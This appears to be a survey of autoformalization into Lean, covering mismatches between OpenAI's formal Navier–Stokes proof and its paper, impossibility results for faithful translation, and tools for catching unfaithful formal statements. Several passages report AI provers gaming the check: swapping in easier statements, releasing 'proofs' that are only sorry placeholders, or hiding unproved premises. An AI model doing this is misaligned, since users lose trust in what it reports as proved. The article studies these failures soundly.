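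- Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

Here B measures the size of w near the origin, A measures the size of its derivatives there, and C is a constant independent of R. The last terms agree, since R⁻¹ · R^(−3/4) = R^(−7/4), but the first terms differ, and A doesn't occur in the paper's bound. If A and B stay bounded, both expressions tend to 0 as R grows.

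The difference arises because the proofs use different facts about Riesz transforms, the operators with which both recover the pressure from the velocities. The paper cites a published theorem about how these operators act on functions whose absolute value, raised to the power 3/2, has a finite integral. The Lean proof uses only the corresponding fact for square-integrable functions, which follows easily from the Fourier transform. It therefore needs an inequality involving the derivatives of w, which introduces A. The AI may have avoided a long formalization of the cited theorem this way. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time, while the paper's bound holds at almost every time.

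The paper gives the number of derivatives and the pressure bound explicitly, so neither mismatch comes from an unstated convention. Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the way such systems work. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the final theorem, and the process doesn't reward it for following the written argument. If the written argument has an error, the process even favors finding a different proof. This agrees with tests by Gui and colleagues, in which most models restored the original number after someone changed it in a proof.

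Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. They have made only a preliminary check of OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, but they expect that a careful check would find substantial mismatches there too. They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text.

### Does it matter if the proof is different?

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other. Leonardo de Moura is less concerned about such differences. In Cole's article, de Moura calls mistakes in the statement of a problem "serious", but finds inconsistencies in how a proof is argued less worrying as long as the solution holds. De Moura, now at Amazon Web Services, also discusses the growing importance of specifications with Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

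De Moura's view seems right for anyone who wants to know whether fluids can blow up under a smooth force, since the final statement is what counts and Lean has checked a proof of it. OpenAI also says only that the code formalizes "the results presented in" its papers, which doesn't commit OpenAI to formalizing the same arguments.

But the line between statements and proofs is less clear inside a long paper, because its lemmas are statements too. The two Navier–Stokes examples involve different bounds as well as different proofs. Someone who needs the bound in Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives can't rely on Lean for it. By de Moura's standard, that mismatch becomes serious as soon as someone reuses the lemma.

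*Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) builds on several of OpenAI's formal lemmas. One of them requires a graph of degree at least 7, while the paper's printed definition requires only at least 5. The paper therefore uses 7 in its Lean definition. This does no harm, because every random graph in the paper has a larger degree. An appendix notes the change and lists the formal statements next to the printed ones, so a reader can see in a few minutes which results Lean has checked and in what form. Bastounis and colleagues had to do a good deal of work to establish this for the Navier–Stokes proof.

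DeMillo and Lipton reject machine formalization altogether. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and using its proof. In November 2026 they applied this argument to OpenAI's release, raising objections about specification, trust in the checker and usefulness.

The objection about specification is the closest to unstated conventions. Its example is Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cubic cavity inside has twice as many of each, so the result is 4, and for a picture frame it is 0. Euler assumed that a polyhedron has no holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed about a century to work out the right definition. A machine that formalizes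 a conjecture can get a definition wrong in the same way and then prove the wrong theorem.

The warning is fair, and the errors in benchmarks support it. But DeMillo and Lipton's examples are Euler and program verifiers from the 1980s, and they name no theorem from OpenAI's release whose definitions are wrong. They also predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" for truly interesting theorems, though the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was already a counterexample.

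Lean's kernel checks a proof regardless of its source, so DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they say that anyone who accepts a Lean-verified paper must trust the language model that produced the argument. Their objection to trusting the checker is stronger, since they report that Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026 and that an independent checker also missed the error. They also cite papers that OpenAI withdrew after the release. The three retractions that Buzzard mentions were all of papers without Lean code, so they are not evidence against formal checking.

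*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, describes the acceptance of a proof as social. It also describes how the debate has changed since 1979: by 2026, mathematicians trusted the kernel to check proofs and asked instead whether the formal statement was the right one.

The remaining objection is that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is correct, because mathematicians learn methods from proofs and apply them elsewhere. OpenAI published papers along with its code, but readers who learn from the written pressure estimate would be learning a method that Lean never checked. The findings of Bastounis and colleagues therefore matter more for those readers than for the theorem itself.

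## Could any procedure always recover the intended meaning?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a number defined in a text exists, and hold that a faithful translator would need to tell. The theorem seems right, but the premise about translators is doubtful, because a translator can write in Lean that the number must exist without knowing whether it does.

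### The least number without a solution

Their example is a textbook that defines n as the least natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. (Natural numbers include 0 here, as in Lean.) The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and calls it obvious that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity holds for every number, so the only question is whether r exists. The answer depends on the equation:

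| Equation | Least n without a solution | r |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² = n | 3 | 1/4 |
| x² + y² + z² = n | 7 | 1/8 |
| x² + y² + z² + w² = n | none | does not exist |

Anyone can find the 3 and the 7 by trying small numbers. The last row is Joseph-Louis Lagrange's theorem, proved in 1770, that every natural number is a sum of four squares.

The claim that n exists has the form "there is an n such that, for all x, y, …, the equation fails". Even for a single n, it can be hard to check that the equation has no solution. Trying all values in turn will find a solution if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends. In his tenth problem, posed in 1900, David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. Building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that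 no such procedure exists.

Their proof turns every computer program into a polynomial equation that contains n and has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. Nine unknowns besides n are enough. A procedure for Hilbert's problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

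In terms of programs, the textbook's n is the first input on which a certain program runs forever, so n exists if there is such an input. Someone with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about halting, could ask it about inputs 0, 1, 2, and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, they will find it, but if it halts on every input, they will never finish asking. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the oracle can always determine whether n exists. Every question of the form "is there an n such that for all x …?" can be turned into a question about whether some textbook's n exists, and logicians have long known that the oracle can't decide all questions of that form.

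### The whole hierarchy

Longer chains of quantifiers, such as "there is an n such that for all z there is an x …", make the problem even harder. Bastounis and colleagues measure this difficulty with the Solvability Complexity Index, the number of successive limits an algorithm needs. The halting problem needs one limit. An algorithm can run the program for t steps and answer "yes" if it has halted and "no" otherwise. As t grows, the answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct, but nobody can tell whether a "no" is final.

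Determining whether the textbook's n exists takes two limits. The procedure checks whether the computation on some input up to N is still running after t steps, first letting t grow without bound and then N. Bastounis and colleagues construct similar definitions whose existence takes three limits, four, or any larger number to determine. A translator that had to handle all of them would face a problem that no finite number of limits solves. Their informal statement that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem" means that it is harder than any problem with a finite index.

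A translator that refused exactly when a described number doesn't exist would settle every statement about natural numbers written with addition, multiplication and quantifiers. For any such statement S, a text can refer to "the least n for which S is true". Since S doesn't mention n, this number is 0 if S is true and doesn't exist if S is false, so the translator would refuse the text exactly when S is false.

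The result applies to a translator that always answers, either with a faithful translation or with the verdict that none is possible. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues accept this and announce further articles on translators that never produce an unfaithful translation. They expect such translators to leave many cases undecided.

### A proof about a number that does not exist

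It might seem that Lean could make the decision. A program could keep revising its translation until Lean accepts one, and if n doesn't exist, it would simply run forever. Bastounis and colleagues show that this fails because of default values. Here is their Lean code for the equation x + y = n, with shorter names and added comments:

```
def p (n x y : ℤ) : ℤ := x + y - n
def B (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, p n x y ≠ 0   -- no solution for this n
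noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n | B n}       -- "the least such n"
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

The equation always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so `B n` is false for every n and the set in the third line is empty. `sInf` returns 0 for an empty set, so Lean's `n₀` is 0, `r` is 1, and the theorem reduces to 4 = 4. The tactic `ring` proves algebraic identities without using the definition of `r`, so the same proof works for any polynomial.

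Bastounis and colleagues are right to call this a mistranslation. In the textbook, n is a number for which the equation has no solution, but Lean gives n the value 0, for which the equation has the solution 0 + 0 = 0.

### Does a translator have to refuse?

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that if n doesn't exist, the passage has no faithful translation and the translator must refrain. Their impossibility result depends on this premise. But Lean can express the passage in at least two ways that don't use a default value:

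```
theorem if_exists (n : ℕ) (hn : IsLeast {m | B m} n)
    (r : ℚ) (hr : r = 1 / (n + 1)) :
    (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring

theorem exists_and : ∃ (n : ℕ) (r : ℚ),
    IsLeast {m | B m} n ∧ r = 1 / (n + 1) ∧
    (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := sorry
```

The condition `IsLeast {m | B m} n` means that n is the least number for which the equation has no solution. `if_exists` takes this condition as a hypothesis. Lean accepts its proof for every polynomial, but the theorem is vacuous if no such n exists. `exists_and` makes the existence of n part of the claim. This claim is true for x² + y² = n, with n = 3, and false for x + y = n, where every n has a solution. A program could write either theorem from a template without knowing anything about the polynomial.

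`exists_and` seems more faithful, because an author who defines n without proving that it exists implicitly claims that it does. If n doesn't exist, that claim is false, and its translation should be false too. FaithformBench applies this standard when it counts a true translation of a false step as a failure. Bastounis and colleagues also apply it when they object to the `sInf` version on the grounds that a faithful translation would imply that some n has no solution. `exists_and` does imply this.

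They also require the translated text to compile, proofs included. For `exists_and`, a translator then has to prove that n exists, and no program can always do that, because in some cases n exists but Lean has no proof of it. If Lean had a proof whenever n exists, a search through all possible proofs would halt exactly when n exists (assuming Lean proves nothing false), and the oracle could tell whether the search halts. Logicians have known about this limit on proving theorems since Kurt Gödel's work of 1931. It doesn't prevent anyone from writing down the statement.

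### Descriptions that refer to nothing

Philosophers disagree about what a sentence means when it describes something that doesn't exist. The standard example is "The present King of France is bald". In *On Denoting* (1905), Bertrand Russell analyzed it as the claim that France has exactly one king and that he is bald, which is false because France has no king. P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that a speaker of this sentence takes the king's existence for granted and doesn't assert it. On Strawson's view, the question of whether the statement is true or false does not arise.

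Gottlob Frege had suggested another remedy in 1892. He argued that every expression in a properly constructed language should refer to something, by special stipulation if necessary. For example, a divergent infinite series could stand for 0. Mathlib's `tsum` follows the same rule.

The `sInf` version of the textbook example therefore follows Frege, and the `exists_and` version follows Russell. The `if_exists` version follows neither Russell nor Strawson exactly, since it is true when n doesn't exist.

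Bastounis and colleagues' best defense is Strawson's view. In the logic that mathematicians use in Lean, every statement is either true or false. If the passage about r is neither, no Lean statement has the same meaning, and refusing to translate it looks reasonable. But a translator can still make the presupposition something to be proved. The function `Nat.find` returns the least number with a given property and takes as input a proof that there is one. The translator can state n's existence as a lemma, mark its proof with `sorry`, and use the lemma to define r. Lean compiles this with a warning, and a reader can see exactly what the author took for granted, though nobody will be able to replace the `sorry` with a proof if n doesn't exist.

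Russell's analysis allows two readings of "The King of France is not bald." It can mean that there is a king and he has hair, which is false, or that there is no bald king, which is true. Similarly, "r is not 1/2" may or may not claim that r exists. A translator has to choose the reading the author meant, and knowing whether r exists wouldn't reveal which reading that is.

### Is this a limit on recovering meaning?

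In *From Dependency to Compositionality*, Pareschi (2026) accepts the impossibility result. Pareschi proposes using a grammar-based parser to turn the output of language models into typed logical formulas, and calls the theorem "a precise bounding, not a refutation" of this approach. The parser can always list the possible readings of a sentence, but Pareschi writes that, by the theorem, no procedure can always choose the faithful one. Pareschi takes this as a reason to check formal statements explicitly against their sources.

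This concedes more than Bastounis and colleagues prove. Their theorem is about whether n exists. An author who believes that n exists means the same thing by the definition whether or not that belief is correct, and a reader can understand the definition without knowing whether it is. "Ambiguity" is a misleading word for this example because the meaning of "the least n" is clear.

There is a better argument for their conclusion. Readers often work out what an author meant by asking which reading is true. They take the constant in Bhargava's theorem to depend on the degree because the theorem would otherwise be false. Suppose an author writes that every natural number has some property and doesn't say whether 0 counts. If 0 lacks the property, a charitable reader will assume that the author starts at 1. But whether 0 has it may depend on whether some program halts, and then no algorithm can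 apply this rule in every case. The rule is only a guide, though, because what an author means is sometimes false. One could also ask the author where the natural numbers start.

Sometimes even the author couldn't say what was meant. Euler may never have decided whether a picture frame counts as a polyhedron, since, as DeMillo and Lipton point out, the concepts for excluding it did not exist in 1750. If he never did, there is no intended meaning for any procedure to recover, however powerful it is.

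### Human translators and ordinary texts

Human translators face the same difficulty as programs. A text from 1980 might define n as the least exponent above 2 for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. No such n exists, but nobody could prove this until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. If a faithful translator must refuse in such cases, a person translating this text then would have had to prove Fermat's Last Theorem before deciding how to handle (r + 1)². In practice, they would have added "if such an n exists" or written to the author.

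The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that every algorithm fails on some polynomials but not how often real texts contain definitions like these. Lean's users already work under a similar limit. Lean normally accepts a recursive function only after establishing that it terminates, and no algorithm can decide termination in general. Lean therefore rejects some harmless definitions, and the user supplies a proof of termination or rewrites the function.

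Reports from practice are mixed, but they don't point to undecidable definitions as the main difficulty. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that it took about 36 hours to formalize a 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vlad Vicol, in 270,000 lines of Lean. The speed doesn't show that the formalization is faithful to the paper, though Armstrong, as a coauthor, is well placed to judge that. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, a human expert can usually tell easily whether a Lean statement matches the informal one, but not when it depends on as many new definitions as the Hodge conjecture does.

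Bastounis and colleagues cite a failure from the spring of 2026, when Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Members of the Lean community soon disputed the claim. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these formalizations without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the project's successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained.

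Bastounis and colleagues blame the errors in Meta's project on the method of guessing until Lean accepts, which they consider bound to fail because no AI can determine when it should refuse. But weak checking of meaning is enough to explain the errors. The project also used AI systems to check faithfulness, and these missed the errors. Human experts recognized them quickly, so finding them didn't require solving an undecidable problem.

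## How can an unfaithful formal statement be found, or prevented?

Human experts quickly noticed errors in Meta's translated textbooks that AI reviewers had missed. But Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich points out in Cole's article that there are too few such experts for the amount of Lean code that AI now produces. Some researchers have therefore built automatic checks for faithfulness, while others try to prevent misformalizations by changing how the translation works.

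### Reading a statement and its definitions

To understand a formal theorem, a reader can skip the proof but has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, stopping at Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have already reviewed. This takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem but far longer for Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of code from more than 900 files. The roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that matter would fill 112 pages at 50 lines a page, and the 10,000 lines behind the proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture would fill 200. The reader also has to know both Lean and the mathematics.

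Reading the code works well when it states a different theorem from the paper, as with OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture. It is less reliable for corner cases. Human reviewers had approved all fifty AnnalsChallenge statements before AI audits found mistakes in eleven of them.

### Language models as judges

A language model can compare a Lean statement with the informal text directly. Alternatively, one model can translate the Lean statement back into words, and another can compare the translation with the original. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses both methods to audit Lean versions of textbook theorems. The direct comparison also includes the surrounding prose, which may contain hypotheses that the theorem doesn't repeat. In the second method, DeepSeek V4 Pro is given only the Lean code to translate, and gpt-oss-120b compares the translation with the textbook. The two models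 come from different families to make them less likely to make the same mistakes. In both methods, the comparing model has to decide whether each version implies the other. If the Lean version has an extra hypothesis, for example, it follows from the textbook's theorem but doesn't imply it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *FormalRx* that back-translation can hide errors. Suppose a theorem about the Euclidean plane uses Lean's `ℝ × ℝ`. A model will probably translate `dist p q` as "the distance between p and q", which matches the original text, although Lean's distance here is the larger of the two coordinate differences.

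A judge can also overlook a condition in a long statement. The judge in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* therefore copies every condition and conclusion from the source into a list, without rewording them, and then looks for each item in the formalization. It does this three times and rejects the formalization if at least two votes are negative. The list helps when a model drops a condition that the text states, but it can't include conditions that the author left out.

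*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on whole projects. For each definition or theorem in a paper, its program LeanTrail retrieves the 20 most similar declarations in the Lean code, and a model is used to judge whether any of them matches. Another program checks whether the proof depends on a `sorry`. The model isn't given that result, and its mistakes can't turn an unproved theorem into a proved one.

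On 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail assigned the correct status to 91.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. A program that always answered "missing" would have scored 51%, because about half of the items had no counterpart in Lean or in the project's plan. About 18% of the items that Gemini reported as fully formalized were not. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognized only about half of the fully formalized items and rejected the others over harmless differences, such as a rounded threshold. GPT-6 Sol's errors are safer for someone deciding whether to trust a theorem. However, only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized, so the figures for these errors are rough.

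One mismatch in these projects involved the order of the quantifiers. The paper bounds the size of a set A of whole numbers up to N that contains no three equally spaced numbers, and its bound involves an absolute constant c. The Lean version introduces c after A and N, so c may depend on both and can be so small that the bound implies little more than that A omits at least one number up to N. The judge identified this and classified the match as partial.

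Judges trained on the output of older translation models are also less accurate on the output of newer ones, according to *Beyond Compilation* (2026). If researchers know a judge's error rates from a sample labeled by people, they can correct its estimate of how many statements are faithful, but they still can't tell which ones are unfaithful. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of faithful statements and 20% of unfaithful ones. If it accepts 55% of a new collection, the true share of faithful statements is 50%, because 0.9 · 50 + 0.2 · 50 = 55.

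### Proving equivalence to a reference

If someone has already written a correct Lean version, a program can try to prove that a new version is equivalent to it. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called BEq. To compare statements P and Q, BEq tries to prove P from Q, then Q from P. In each direction, it starts with Lean's own search command and then tries short proofs suggested by a language model. For example, one version of a theorem might describe a group with an even number of elements as `Fintype.card G % 2 = 0` and another as `Even (card G)`. A one-line proof derives either condition from the other.

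BEq allows only a few basic tactics. With an unrestricted prover, any two true theorems would count as equivalent, since each can be proved with or without assuming the other. Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that "1 + 1 = 2" would then be equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem.

Liu and colleagues had experts compare 200 machine-written statements with reference statements from ProofNet. The experts judged 70 pairs equivalent and the other 130 different. The table shows how many equivalent and how many different pairs each of four methods accepted.

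| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 70) | Different pairs accepted (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the new statement | 70 | 130 |
| Both statements unfold to the same definition | 8 | 0 |
| Majority vote of DeepSeek-V2.5 | 60 | 25 |
| BEq | 51 | 0 |

BEq's precision, the share of accepted pairs that are truly equivalent, was therefore 100%. Its recall, the share of equivalent pairs that it accepted, was 72.9%. DeepSeek-V2.5 is an old model, and current judges would probably do better. A later variant, BEq+, uses no language model and gives the same answer every time. Min and colleagues report that BEq+ has a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%. It can still accept a pair that is not equivalent if both statements are very easy to prove, such as n · 1 = n and n + 0 = n.

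These figures measure agreement with the reference, which may be wrong. Researchers have corrected 118 of ProofNet's 371 original statements, nearly a third, and at least 58 of the 672 in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. If the reference and the new statement lack the same hypothesis, they still match under BEq. Statements from a new research paper usually have no reference to compare against.

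It isn't always clear which statements should count as equivalent. The integral of 2x³ ln(x² + 1) from 0 to 1 is 1/4. Most people would say that "this integral is positive" and "1/4 is positive" are different statements, although evaluating the integral turns the first into the second. Min and colleagues conclude that anyone designing an equivalence check has to choose how much calculation to allow.

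### Learned scores and error labels

*FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to score how well a Lean statement matches an informal one. The score is the average of certainty and similarity. Certainty is the typical probability the model assigns to each piece of the Lean code after reading the informal text. Similarity measures how close the model's internal representations of the two texts are. A score above 0.7 counts as a match.

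In one example from FormalAlign, 7 ligs equal 4 lags and 9 lags equal 20 lugs, and the problem is to show that 80 lugs equal 63 ligs. The Lean version ends with `80 * c = 63`, where c is the value of a lug, which omits the value of a lig. Its similarity is 0.94 but its certainty is 0.25, so its score is about 0.59 and FormalAlign rejects the statement.

Lu and colleagues tested FormalAlign by mixing each correct statement with 21 incorrect ones. On simple Mathlib theorems, its precision was 93.7% and its recall 86.4%. On the miniF2F test problems, these fell to 66.7% and 63.4%, so a third of the statements it accepted were labeled incorrect. They made the incorrect statements by changing a constant, an exponent, a variable's type or an equals sign, by adding a variable, or by pairing the text with a different theorem. None of these changes removes a hypothesis. Adding an unused real variable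 doesn't change a statement's meaning, so FormalAlign's score falls when it correctly accepts a statement altered this way.

Wang and colleagues sort misformalizations into 28 categories, including missing premises, swapped quantifiers and truncated arithmetic, such as 3 − 5 = 0 in the natural numbers. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to plant such errors in correct statements, then trained a model, FormalRx-8B, on the results. The model classifies a statement as faithful or unfaithful and, if it is unfaithful, gives the error's category, its location and a proposed correction. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.71 for the error category. It located 75% of the errors and corrected 73%. Mistakes that models make on their own may be harder to find than planted ones.

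In 2026 a workshop at the ICML conference ran a public challenge with these four tasks. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) describes an entry with an F1 score of 0.73 for the decision and an accuracy of 0.77 for corrections. Its overall score was only 0.34, which suggests that it did much worse at locating and classifying errors. Vu and colleagues found that splitting the work into many separate stages gave worse results than having the model judge and correct a statement together.

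### Trying to refute the statement

A prover can also try to prove the negation of a statement. If it succeeds, the statement is false, so either the translation or the source is wrong. This check needs no reference or judge. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) combines it with a similarity score, a list of the axioms behind each proof and a search for forbidden tactics.

They applied ProofGate to published solutions from AI provers. All 635 proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover passed the axiom check, although eleven of Kimina's also required trusting Lean's compiler. But the similarity score flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test problems as misaligned. That is close to the rate experts found in other work, though similar rates don't show that the score flagged the right problems. The released "proofs" by Goedel-Prover-V2 were the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in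 place of a proof.

Refutation can't expose a statement that is true but too weak, such as `primes_are_odd`, the vacuous theorem about a prime equal to 4. A prover can look for vacuous theorems by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, but this doesn't expose a theorem that omits half of the intended conclusion.

### The zero-derivative theorem as a test

The Lean statement that f is constant if `deriv f x = 0` for every x is a hard test for these checks. It is false because Lean also sets `deriv f x` to 0 when f has no derivative at x. The table shows how each check would probably do, judging by how it works.

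| Check | Would it notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading | if the reader knows the default value | the code looks like the textbook theorem |
| Model comparing Lean with the text | uncertain | the wording matches closely |
| Back-translation | probably not | it would reproduce the textbook's sentence |
| BEq | yes, with a correct reference | only one of the two implications holds |
| FormalAlign | probably not | a literal translation should score well |
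| FormalRx-8B | possibly | its training includes missing premises |
| Proving the negation | yes, in Lean | the step function is a counterexample |

Suppose BEq compares the false theorem with a reference that also requires f to be differentiable. The false theorem immediately implies the reference because it has fewer hypotheses. To prove the converse, BEq would have to show that any f with `deriv f x = 0` everywhere is differentiable, which is false.

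To find a counterexample, a prover has to try an unusual function. Functions like x² and sin x can't be counterexamples because their derivatives aren't zero everywhere, and constant functions satisfy the theorem. In Isabelle, even a perfect prover couldn't disprove the theorem, because the axioms don't determine whether it is true.

### When is a successful proof evidence?

A completed proof rules out every misformalization that would have made the statement false, which is why Buzzard treats Axiom's proof as strong evidence that its statement is faithful. A proof is weaker evidence when the theorem is only that some constant exists. If the constant in the formal version can depend on everything else, the theorem may be trivial, and proving it would not reveal the mistake.

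Bastounis and colleagues warn that the evidence also weakens if the prover can change the statement. Suppose an AI tries ten versions of a theorem and keeps the one it can prove. The proof shows that this version is true, but a version missing half of the conclusion would be just as likely to be true.

### Challenge files and comparator

A challenge file prevents such changes by fixing the statement in advance. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) argued that the Lean community should write such files for many open problems, so that everyone who announces a solution has the same target. Comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify, then compare each submission with the file.

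They can't show that the target was right. If the challenge file contained the false zero-derivative theorem, comparator would reject every attempted proof, since no valid one can exist. If it contained `primes_are_odd`, comparator would accept the one-line proof. In the discussion that Rute started, Boris Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

A challenge file can also be correct but state a weaker result than the paper does. The one for OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture contains only a corollary, so a successful check does not verify the main theorem.

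Formal statements of famous conjectures are easier to check, because many people read the same file. Elliot Glazer thought that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had already received thorough scrutiny. Timothy Chow considered an ordinary lemma in a preprint much harder to check, since an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches it, even with a cooperative author.

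### Listing assumptions and cited results

Research papers rely on published theorems that nobody has formalized. A Lean project can include such a theorem as a hypothesis instead of proving it. Lean's list of axioms doesn't include hypotheses, so a reader could easily overlook that the result is conditional. If the formal hypothesis is stronger than the published theorem, it may be false, and the result would then be worthless.

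Vechev's HumanLean makes its formalizations easier to read by adding the assumptions and the cited external results. A mathematician can then compare each cited theorem with its source. In Cole's article, Leonardo de Moura questions whether another AI tool is the right solution. *PaperFormalizer* also lists the cited results it hasn't proved. It downloads each source or requests it from the author, then reports where the paper relies on a source for more than the source states.

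The audit instructions in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* include a simple search for words such as "bridge", "residual" and "assumptions" in the code. Such names often belong to premises that an AI agent has packaged to prove later. A theorem that depends on them may be useful inside the project, but under the instructions it doesn't count as the paper's theorem.

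### Languages closer to ordinary mathematics

A mathematician could avoid translation by writing in a controlled language, a restricted form of English that a program can parse. Naproche, a proof checker that works with Isabelle, accepts texts in one such language, ForTheL. Users can check what a theorem means by reading it, without learning Lean's notation.

Naproche also tries to prove that a term's conditions hold wherever the text uses it. If a text defines the derivative only for differentiable functions, Naproche will reject "f′(x) = 0" for an arbitrary f. This would catch the zero-derivative mistake when somebody writes the theorem. But the author has to follow Naproche's grammar and state every definition exactly.

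Ordinary mathematical texts can leave unclear whether a variable stands for one value or for every value in a range. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (Hui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Let xₙ = aⁿ⁺¹ (0 < a < 1)". Its Lean version begins by asserting that such an a exists and picking one. That is right if the author of the text only needs an example, but the result is too weak if the author means every a between 0 and 1. A model that writes Lean directly has to choose between these readings immediately.

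Their Relaxed Natural Formal Language, from June 2026, delays such choices. A language model first rewrites the text in a fixed grammar but may leave symbols ambiguous. A later stage then settles their meaning. For example, |x| can mean the absolute value of a number or the number of elements in a set. The system resolves it as follows:

1. The first translation records what the text reveals about x. The phrase "for every real number x" produces the note `IsReal(x)`.
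2. A program derives further notes from how the text uses x. If x appears where only a set makes sense, the program adds `IsSet(x)`.
3. If the notes allow only one meaning, the program chooses it.
4. Otherwise a language model chooses from the remaining meanings.

The model can't invent a new meaning in the last step, though it can still pick the wrong one.

Unstated quantifiers are harder. Suppose a proof states that f(x) = (c + 1)/2 − x²/2 and concludes that f(x) = f(−x). If the first equation were about a single number x, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the equation wouldn't determine f(−x). The equation has to hold for all x, although the text doesn't say so. Here a language model marks which lines are about all x. A program then checks that the marks cover every undeclared variable and that the model changed nothing else.

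Hui and colleagues tested the first stage on a textbook of 3,600 analysis problems. A small model, trained on 2,000 of them, produced usable output for 83.6% of the remaining problems on its first attempt. Output counted as usable if the system could derive well-defined proof obligations from it, whether or not anyone proved these obligations or compared them with the text. The method suits symbols with several possible meanings, but it helps less with an omitted condition, such as n ≥ 3 in Bhargava's theorem, because there is no ambiguous symbol to resolve.

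### Formalizing a whole theory

Many misformalizations come from definitions that a model has to write itself because Mathlib lacks them. Min and colleagues argue that researchers should formalize whole theories, including the definitions, examples and lemmas, instead of isolated theorems. To state the Pythagorean theorem in Euclidean geometry, for instance, one must first introduce points and the relation "on the same side of a line", then angles and triangles, and then basic lemmas. The best system they cite formalized 71.4% of the theorems in this setting, but people had written everything those theorems depended on.

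In April 2026, Min and colleagues knew of no system that attempted the lower levels and no benchmark for whole theories. Work on larger texts had already begun, however. In February, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) presented M2F, a system for turning textbooks and papers into complete Lean projects. In November, *Paper2Lean* (2026) reported on 20 papers in mathematical optimization. Its system formalizes each paper on top of a shared library of background theory that Mathlib lacks or states in an unsuitable form.

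Developing a theory tests its definitions. For example, if a definition of "convex" is wrong, some standard lemma about convex functions will probably fail. In the discussion about challenge files, Joseph Myers made the related point that people may need to prove more facts about a new definition before it enters Mathlib, to be confident that it is correct. At the time, Formal Conjectures contained over 4,000 lines of supporting code that had not yet gone into Mathlib.

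If 20 papers rely on a shared library that contains a wrong definition, and that definition happens to satisfy the lemmas, all 20 formalizations can inherit the mistake. But a reader has to check each shared definition only once, instead of checking 20 separate versions.

### Asking the author

The most direct way to learn what a text means is to ask its author. *PaperFormalizer* makes this part of the translation. One AI agent splits the paper into definitions and results, and another looks for ambiguities and errors before any Lean code is written. If one reading is clearly the most plausible in context, the agent adopts it and shows it to the author, who can change it. Otherwise, the agent stops and asks the author.

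If a theorem fails only in a degenerate case, such as a random quantity with zero variance, the agent adds a condition to exclude that case. It reports a theorem as wrong only if there is a counterexample within the theorem's intended scope. Repairs that would substantially change a main result need the author's approval.

The team used the system on its own paper about the effect of a treatment when random noise takes extreme values. The agent made 94 readings explicit and raised four questions that only the authors could answer, such as whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size. Five of the paper's seven results didn't hold as printed.

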